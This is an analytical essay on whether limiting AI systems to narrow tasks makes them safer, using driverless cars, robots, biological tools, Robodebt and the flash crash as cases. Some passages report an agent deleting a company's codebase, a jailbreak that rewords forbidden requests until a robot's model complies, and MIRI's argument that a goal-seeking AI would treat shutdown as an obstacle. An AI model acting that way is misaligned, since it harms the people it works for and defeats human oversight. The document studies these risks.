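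A narrow system's failure stays in one domain only if nobody elsewhere acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. The system had a narrow task, but its error sent bomber crews rushing to their stations. The alarm ended when people compared the warning with information from other systems.

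### Is autonomy the real problem?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, use the false missile warning to argue for limits on autonomy. They describe five levels of AI agent. At the lowest level, a program displays a language model's output. At the next three, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote, then chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

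They considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people increase as users give up control. They also found that some benefits, such as efficiency, increase, but they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They therefore oppose developing fully autonomous agents but would allow agents that leave people some control. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code, so in practice controlling them depends largely on how well the restrictions around them hold.

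Mitchell and colleagues don't show that breadth is harmless. They list versatility as a separate feature of agents but don't examine how risk changes with versatility when autonomy stays the same. Some of their examples depend on both versatility and autonomy, such as an agent that can empty a bank account because its owner let it make purchases. They also based their conclusions on product descriptions and earlier research rather than measuring harm themselves.

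The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats all three properties as sources of risk. It considers systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence the hardest to control, and proposes research on limiting each one:

- To limit autonomy, developers can confine an agent to a "sandbox", an environment that restricts what it can affect. The Consensus mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.
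- To limit generality, they can try to remove a model's abilities in dangerous subjects, though current methods are not robust.
- To limit intelligence, they can use a model that is only as capable as the job requires. Summarising a document rarely takes the strongest model available.

By this reasoning, a future car that drives better than any person would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because driving is all it can do, though it could still kill people in a crash. The Consensus concedes that these methods are not always reliable or competitive, and it gives no measure of how far reducing one property makes up for increasing another.

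### A general system without goals

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be broad and capable but not autonomous. It would estimate probabilities on any subject without trying to bring anything about. Drexler's collection of distinct services, described in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, also separates breadth from autonomy. Together, the services could cover almost any task, and agents would be only one kind of product among them.

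*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger in current models to goals that nobody intended. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Training that rewards answers people like may teach it to influence people. The proposed Scientist AI would learn from records of who said what instead of imitating text. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The system would record only that the company said so, and would estimate separately whether it was true.

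Training would also never reward the system for the effects of its predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could cause a run on the bank and so come true. Under Bengio and colleagues' rules, developers couldn't favour a predictor for influencing events in this way.

The predictor could then supervise an ordinary AI agent. Suppose the agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the probability of a serious outage with the patch, p₁, and without it, p₀. In simplified form, the system blocks the patch if

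ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If the patch would raise the probability of an outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the left side is about 2.3, meaning that the odds rise roughly tenfold. A threshold of 0.7, which allows the odds to double, would block the patch.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

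P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Some share of the possible predictors that score equally well in training would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any score, and C is the most that training could multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is very small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. But they haven't measured either number, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether training could accidentally favour coordinated errors.

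The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the proposal, warns that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer, and telling it what happened. So even if developers build a general system without autonomy, its users could add it fairly easily.

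### Goals on a larger board

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, considers goal pursuit hard to avoid in very capable systems. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that solving long-term problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which never stops playing to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. A system that could complete large projects in the real world would need similar persistence and flexibility. If its goal were not the one its developers intended, people who tried to correct it or turn it off would be obstacles to that goal.

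Stockfish's persistence is harmless because it can only choose chess moves. MIRI worries about the same behaviour in a superintelligent system that acts in the physical world. Breadth matters a great deal in this argument because it determines which actions the system can use to pursue its goal. MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, which is a much narrower demand than confining every AI system to one task.

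The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment that shows how narrowness limits the consequences of a wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Even this very narrow agent had learned the wrong goal, but the worst it could do was miss a coin.

*chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a program trained to win in a narrow domain won't necessarily try to win in the real world. One reply is that MIRI expects a general system to be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is in chess, but doesn't expect Stockfish itself to pursue anything outside chess. A counterargument is that all AI training is somewhat narrow, because no training environment is as complex as the world, so a system might persist only in situations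 like those it met in training. Agents that work for days on real computers should provide better evidence about this than chess programs.

### How breadth can make a system safer

Narrowness can be dangerous. A fall alarm can't recognise a stroke or a gas leak, and Aguirre accepts that narrowness may make systems fail in unusual cases. A general assistant might notice its owner's slurred speech and call an ambulance, even if nobody had designed it to detect strokes.

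Breadth can also help a system understand instructions. Uuk and colleagues use computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between three kinds of control. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control it applies common sense, and under intention-based control it tries to work out what the person wants. Literal obedience is unsafe, as Weld and Etzioni showed with their program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. A system that knew why people keep files could avoid this mistake. But the more freely a system interprets its orders, the harder its behaviour is to predict, so people give up some control. Knowledge doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The agent that deleted a company's codebase presumably ran on a language model that could have explained the harm in doing so.

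Whether breadth makes a system safer overall depends partly on how often unusual cases arise. Suppose a narrow system fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, while a general system fails in 0.3% and 10%.

| Share of cases that are unusual | Narrow system's failure rate | General system's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.31% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.60% | 0.40% |

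With these invented numbers, the narrow system would be safer in a factory where almost nothing unexpected happens, and the general one might be safer in a private home. Testers can measure failure rates in ordinary cases, but it is much harder to estimate how often unusual cases will arise, or how a general system will handle one that nobody has imagined.

A designer could use a general model to watch for unusual dangers but allow it only to alert a person, much as Scientist AI could block an agent's action without taking one itself. The system would have broad knowledge but very few ways to act on it. It would also need a low rate of false alarms. If it made 1,000 observations a day and raised a false alarm on 1% of them, it would alert that person ten times a day without cause, and they would soon stop responding.

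## What do driverless cars and robots show about limited scope?

A driverless taxi does only one job, but it works without a human driver and can kill people if it drives badly. It combines low generality with high autonomy and high capability, so it is a good practical test of whether a narrow system is safe when it acts alone. Unlike most AI systems, driverless taxis also have several years of crash records that researchers can compare with those of human drivers.

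### How a driverless service grows

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. On the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving inside such a domain, and a Level 5 vehicle would do it anywhere. Level 5 vehicles don't yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund. Every driverless taxi is therefore limited in scope.

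Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has widened its domain city by city. Its public driverless service started in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes an expansion process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Mileage grew quickly after a city opened. In Phoenix, the cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024.

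Waymo also added one kind of road at a time. Its driverless service stayed off freeways through 2024, and the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that a year later the company allowed them in five of its operating areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin).

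In California, two agencies review an expansion of where driverless cars can operate. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a wider operating domain, covering more of northern and southern California, on 21 November 2025. Waymo then had to update its passenger safety plan and submit it to the California Public Utilities Commission, which gave its approval nearly nine months after the DMV did (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

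### How often the cars hurt people

Waymo calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77).

Waymo counts every crash that injured someone, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The human crash rate comes from police records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this last correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

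Other differences are harder to adjust for. The traffic estimates can't be broken down by time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. None of the cities has much snow. And the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo's cars could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies a great deal by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. This makes sense because a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the car behind.

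Waymo has a stake in these results, although anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%, and in Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than the human one. The researchers also found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the kinds of street its cars use may explain part of the difference. The president of IIHS,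 where the researchers work, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which were about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes of driverless cars from all US operators with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes. Having no passenger makes a crash less likely to injure someone but doesn't change how often cars crash. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

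Newer cars don't explain the result either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with recent human-driven models, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

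A narrow system can evidently act alone in public and hurt fewer people than human drivers do. It is less clear whether narrowness is the reason, since no general-purpose system has driven a comparable distance on the same streets. But repeating one task for hundreds of millions of miles made it possible to measure the system's safety.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Because fatal crashes are so rare, 271.3 million miles is much weaker evidence about them. The national rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). If Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the 3/n rule would put their true rate below about 1.11 per 100 million miles. Even that record would show only that they were probably no deadlier than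 average. Using a different estimate of the national rate could also change the conclusion. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half.

The national rate is a poor comparison because it counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues' figures allow a better one. In Waymo's cities, away from freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A two-car collision counts twice, once for each driver, which makes the rate comparable with the number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

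The same method that gives the 3/n rule also gives a limit when the record isn't clean.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | True rate per 100 million miles is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Researchers could say with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate of 2.2 only if Waymo had no more than one fatal crash. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for statistical significance. Its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 at human rates. That is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes, but the death rate remains uncertain.

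The calculation also treats every mile as a trial of the same system under the same conditions. Waymo regularly changes its software and extends its domain, so its record on older miles may not predict its record on newer ones. Two months after its cars passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, they began to fail in a way that driving on city streets was unlikely to reveal.

### The freeway ban

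On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five similar incidents followed on 19 April, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

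Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding some other hazard, or both. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities, slowed the cars where there might be construction and let staff give more remote help. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Phoenix came first.

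The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit, which will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to operate on city streets.

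The limited domain made this precise response possible. The DMV only had to remove freeways, which any map can identify, from the permit of a company that owned every affected car. It didn't have to diagnose the software or decide whether driverless cars were acceptable in general. But a serious failure in ordinary city driving leaves a city taxi service with no obvious part to withdraw. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped all its driverless operations that October.

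The incidents also show where such a limit is weak. Unlike freeways, construction zones may appear overnight, so a rule that allowed the cars on freeways but not in construction zones would require them to recognise the zones, which they had failed to do. A limit on scope is much easier to enforce when the system doesn't need good judgement to tell where the limit is.

This case also gives some support to the view that narrow systems are brittle. A driver who had never seen police hold back traffic would probably still realise that the patrol cars were there for a reason and that overtaking them was a bad idea. That requires knowing what police do, which has little to do with steering. But a broader system might not have done better. Waymo gave wrong priorities as one of the causes, and a car that knew all about roadworks could still rank them below some other danger.

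Waymo keeps its cars narrow in scope and lets them draw on a person's broader understanding. In a confusing situation, the car can contact a staff member, who gives it information about its surroundings. But if the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may not detect that it needs help.

### Robots behind fences and robots that take orders

A traditional factory robot has simpler limits than a driverless car. It might weld the same joint thousands of times behind a fence, with a switch that stops it when someone opens the gate. It therefore doesn't need to recognise people or judge what would hurt them.

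ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allows robots to work beside people. The 2025 edition includes methods such as slowing or stopping the robot as someone approaches, and limiting its force so that contact doesn't cause injury. It applies these methods to the whole application as well as to the robot, because a slow arm that is safe when it moves foam blocks may be dangerous when it holds a knife.

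Under ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machines, designers first set the machine's limits, including its intended use, its users, the space it needs and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then identify hazards and reduce them. ISO 13482 applies similar thinking to personal care robots, such as those that fetch objects or help people walk. The procedure works well if designers can describe in advance what people will do with the machine.

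A robot run by a general-purpose language model makes this much harder, because its owner can give it a new task just by speaking. The model turns the request into a series of actions, such as going to the kitchen and picking up a cup. If a robot has 20 actions and can apply each to any of 50 objects, it has 1,000 options at each step and a billion possible three-step plans. Most of these plans are pointless or harmless, but no designer could assess them one by one.

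In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested how language models would direct robots. In one set of tests, they described people by characteristics such as nationality, religion and disability and asked how a robot should treat them. The answers included labelling mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy. In another set, they asked whether harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several accepted using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

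Limiting a robot's force doesn't prevent every harm it can cause. A robot could take away a person's cane slowly and gently, without exceeding a safe pressure, and leave them unable to cross the room. The harm comes from the purpose of the action, which a standard for safe contact doesn't address.

These tests measured only what models wrote, and a finished product might have other safeguards. The models are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more of these requests. But some experiments have used real robots. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) built a program that rewords a forbidden request until the model accepts it and produces commands the robot can carry out. It worked on a wheeled robot and a robot dog, and often succeeded on every attempt.

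One possible remedy is to give the model written rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested many sets of them in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, and the best result agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. That is a useful improvement over no rules, but a poor substitute for restricting where the robot can operate. If a household robot faced ten doubtful requests a year and had an independent 84.3% chance of handling each one well, it would get at least one wrong in about four years out of five.

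A designer can combine the two approaches. A separate program could limit the robot's speed and force, as with the hospital's infusion pump, and the model could choose from a short list of actions that excludes handling knives or anything a person is leaning on. But as with the construction zones, the second exclusion works only if the robot can recognise when someone is leaning on something.

### What carries over to software

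Software agents have no fence or road map, but they do have boundaries of a kind.

| System | What keeps it within its scope | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced welding robot | A fence and a gate switch | Someone bypasses the switch |
| Driverless taxi | A map, sensors and a permit | Conditions change inside the permitted area |
| Household robot run by a language model | A list of actions, and limits on speed and force | A permitted action serves a harmful purpose |
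| Software agent | Accounts, tools and a sandbox | Someone adds a tool, or the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox |

A company can let an agent read invoices without letting it pay them. If the agent makes mistakes in one area, the company can remove its access there and leave the rest in place, much as California did with freeways. So the lesson about withdrawing part of a domain carries over fairly well, as long as someone controls every copy. Waymo owned all its recalled vehicles and updated them within two weeks, but a developer can't do the same with a model it has released for anyone to download.

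The safety record of driverless cars is harder to reproduce for software. Driverless cars have a natural unit of exposure, the mile, along with compulsory crash reports and a baseline from billions of miles of human driving. Even so, researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors publish little or no mileage. Software has no equivalent of the mile. One task may be answering an email and the next rebuilding a database, so a combined figure would mean little.

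Physical limits also help contain mistakes, and software often lacks such limits. A driverless car that enters a closed lane endangers the people near it, but it can be in only one place at a time. A software agent with the wrong permissions can change thousands of records in different cities before anyone notices.

Many of the limits people want for software are more like the construction zone than the freeway. An operator can block access to a bank account as definitely as a map can exclude a road. But an agent that must not give legal advice has to recognise when it is being asked for some, such as when a tenant wants help wording a letter to her landlord.

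## How can a narrow system do great harm?

Narrowness alone doesn't make a system safe, although Waymo's cars do only one job and hurt fewer people than human drivers do. A system's one job may be dangerous in itself. A dull administrative task can go wrong for hundreds of thousands of people at once, and several systems that are harmless alone can cause damage together. Someone who wants to control other people may also use a narrow system that works as intended.

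### Models that design molecules

Drug companies use AI to search for molecules that might work as medicines, and the software normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. Before an arms-control conference, the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had its software look for toxic molecules instead. It generated 40,000 within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The researchers, who had spent decades using computers to improve health, admitted that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

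Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, but did not show that its new molecules were really poisonous. In *A different shade of grey*, Von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that these tools can be misused, but thought AI-designed chemical weapons were very unlikely ever to be more than a theoretical threat. In this view, new rules would hamper science and protect nobody. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are more worried. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they warn that models which check medicines for toxicity could in principle help people with little training to identify harmful chemicals. They also want to use similar models to improve detection and protective equipment.

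Biology has many more such systems. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. Developers train them on biological data to do things like predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite a survey that found 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Zakaria's presentation of the survey, *Global Risk Index* (2026), gives a total of 1,131.

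Only a minority of the tools seem dangerous. The surveyors shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced and assessed 57 in detail. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 caused high concern and another 15 needed a closer look. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the high-concern tools (8 of the 13) were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers evidently weren't guarding the riskier tools more closely.

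A narrow system can also be harder to safeguard than a general one. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse when someone asks for help with a weapon, though the training sometimes fails. A protein model typically receives a molecular sequence or structure, not a request in words. It has no information about what the user intends, so, as Chan and colleagues observe, it cannot refuse. Its developer can restrict who uses it, but not after publishing it for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological tools. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots.

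### How much danger the biological tools add

Bengio and colleagues find substantial uncertainty about how far AI increases the overall risk of biological and chemical attacks. An attacker would have to complete a series of difficult steps, and software helps with only some of them. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, studied ESM3, a protein-design model whose smallest version is free to download. They judged that it could make four of seven steps easier, though they call these judgements subjective. (Whether European law covers such a model is disputed.)

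A tool that helps with only some of the seven steps could still make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has an independent 30% chance of completing each step. The chance of completing all seven is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600. If a tool raised the chance to 45% at four of the steps, the overall chance would increase about fivefold, to about 1 in 900. But if the attacker could not complete one of the other three, the overall chance would be zero with or without the tool.

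Sceptics think the remaining steps are the real obstacle. Frosst, Hooker and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research, found much of it speculative, and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. Some later evidence supports them. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a separate study done entirely on computers, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested general models, but someone using a narrow tool would face the same practical difficulties in a laboratory. In August 2026, Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap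 for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra was more concerned about open-source tools than about those that drug companies keep to themselves.

The tools are improving, however. Researchers have used biological models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that was experimentally confirmed to work. That would be much harder, partly because it requires predicting how a microbe causes disease. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes current models' ability to do this as limited.

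Better evidence will be hard to get. A realistic test of whether AI helps people make weapons might itself break the law, so researchers use harmless tasks instead. They also tend to test one tool at a time, which could make the danger look smaller or larger than it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines how general-purpose agents can now choose and run specialised biological tools for people who don't know how to use them. This development lends some support to the case for narrow systems, because although a protein model may supply the dangerous ability, a general system makes it available to more people.

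### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. This calculation compared what people had reported earning with the tax office's records.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she has no income. The tax office knows only that she earned $26,000 that year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Based on her average income, she was entitled to only $150 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have been overpaid $450 each time and to owe the government $5,850, when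 she actually owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the sort of people who claim benefits for part of a year.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

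Robodebt's central calculation needed no machine learning and could have been done on paper. The system had almost no generality and very little capability. It was so harmful because it was applied to so many people and had the power of the government behind it. A rule that limited AI systems to one task would not have restricted the number of people affected or the government's power over them.

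### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission describes how several automated trading programs contributed.

An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other firms' high-speed programs bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, those programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

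Each program followed a rule that was sensible by itself, but the combination caused trouble. Tying sales to volume normally stops a large sale from swamping a quiet market, and a high-speed trader limits its losses by not holding much for long. Suppose that 10,000 contracts normally change hands in a minute, so the first program sells 900. If the high-speed programs then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the first program sells 3,600 in the next minute, although no new long-term buyers have appeared. The price falls and other traders sell or withdraw, leaving even fewer buyers for the next batch.

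Engineers could have tested either kind of program alone, in an ordinary market, without finding this problem. The crash required only a lack of coordination, not collusion. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes collusion, in which some agents secretly cooperate at the expense of others, from coordination, in which independent agents arrange their actions so they don't interfere with each other. The programs may not have been the only cause, since US authorities later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, whose deceptive orders they said had contributed to the crash.

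AI agents could fail in similar ways. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can spread and grow as agents pass work to one another, although there is little evidence of this yet in deployed systems. Drexler's separate services would therefore need safeguards between them as well as within them. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes a comparable problem in biology, where AI, biological data and manufacturing are each useful alone but more dangerous when someone combines them.

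### Surveillance and power

In the crash, the programs together had an effect that their owners didn't want. AI researcher Richard Ngo has considered what narrow systems might do when their owners get what they want. In an analysis he calls very speculative, he set aside the danger from AI agents with goals of their own and asked which risks would remain.

Ngo begins with inequality. Automation could make most human skills far less valuable, as it did the labour of horses. He doesn't think this would necessarily be a disaster, because the world would also be much richer, and poor people could insist on a share if they kept their political power. He is more worried that they might lose that power. A ruling group can be smaller if it hands more of the work of keeping control to AI, and at the extreme, one person could rule permanently.

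Narrow systems could let a government watch its population with far fewer officers. Suppose a police officer can watch 100 people. Watching ten million people then takes 100,000 officers, any of whom might leak a document or refuse an order. If one program recognises faces, another transcribes phone calls and a third flags unusual payments, each officer might be able to watch 10,000 people. The government would then need only 1,000 officers, and it could choose the most loyal.

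Ngo also thinks a narrow system could become very good at manipulating people. It would have plenty of data to learn from, the task is fairly self-contained, and human psychology changes slowly, so the data doesn't go out of date. He expects governments to ban the most powerful kind of manipulation, which targets particular people such as politicians, and expects detection tools to become as common as spam filters. Mass propaganda would probably affect each person less, but he thinks it would be harder to suppress. He regards AI-driven addiction as a likely public health problem but not a catastrophe.

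Ngo is less worried about a bug in a single AI system that runs an electricity grid. It could cause havoc, but he thinks it is predictable enough for ordinary precautions to handle. One reader was not sure that this applied to deliberate misuse, and suggested that someone might use narrow AI to manipulate stock markets, citing the flash crash as evidence of how fragile they are. Ngo considers war between great powers a more pressing concern, because AI could make it harder for a country to be sure that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

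Some of this analysis is not about narrow systems. Ngo's permanent dictatorship scenario assumes AI advanced enough to give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else. Automating most jobs would take either general systems or an enormous number of narrow ones. Surveillance and propaganda are more convincing examples of harm from narrow systems because they require much less. Ngo's first suggestion for dealing with them is to apply existing kinds of law, such as limits on mass surveillance, to the new technology.

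### Can people still intervene?

Supporters of narrow AI can reply that people chose to do most of these things and could have stopped. None of the systems deceived its operators or resisted being switched off. These cases do differ from the loss of control that worries MIRI, but being able to intervene only helps if someone does so in time.

Officials could have stopped Robodebt at any point. The scheme was also easy to check, since anyone could compare the averages with a sample of payslips. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court. The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard of officials ignoring serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. A settlement of $1.2 billion followed in 2020. So the reply is correct about Robodebt, but people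 took more than four years to use the control they had.

The flash crash happened too fast for anyone to think about it, and another narrow program interrupted it. The futures exchange had an automatic mechanism that paused trading for five seconds when prices were at risk of falling too far, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. People kept control in this case only because they had decided beforehand when trading should stop and had the authority to undo some of the damage.

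Biological tools are a harder case for the reply. A person would have to decide to misuse one and would still need materials, equipment and skill, so the authorities would have several chances to catch them. For example, companies that manufacture DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past some of these checks, which companies have since improved. But nobody can recall a published model, so the developer can best intervene before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

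The reply works least well for surveillance. The authority to switch the system off belongs to the people who benefit from it, not to the people it watches. The system may be perfectly controllable in the engineer's sense, doing one task reliably and stopping on command, but that reliability makes things worse for the people it watches.

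## Can a capable system be made narrow?

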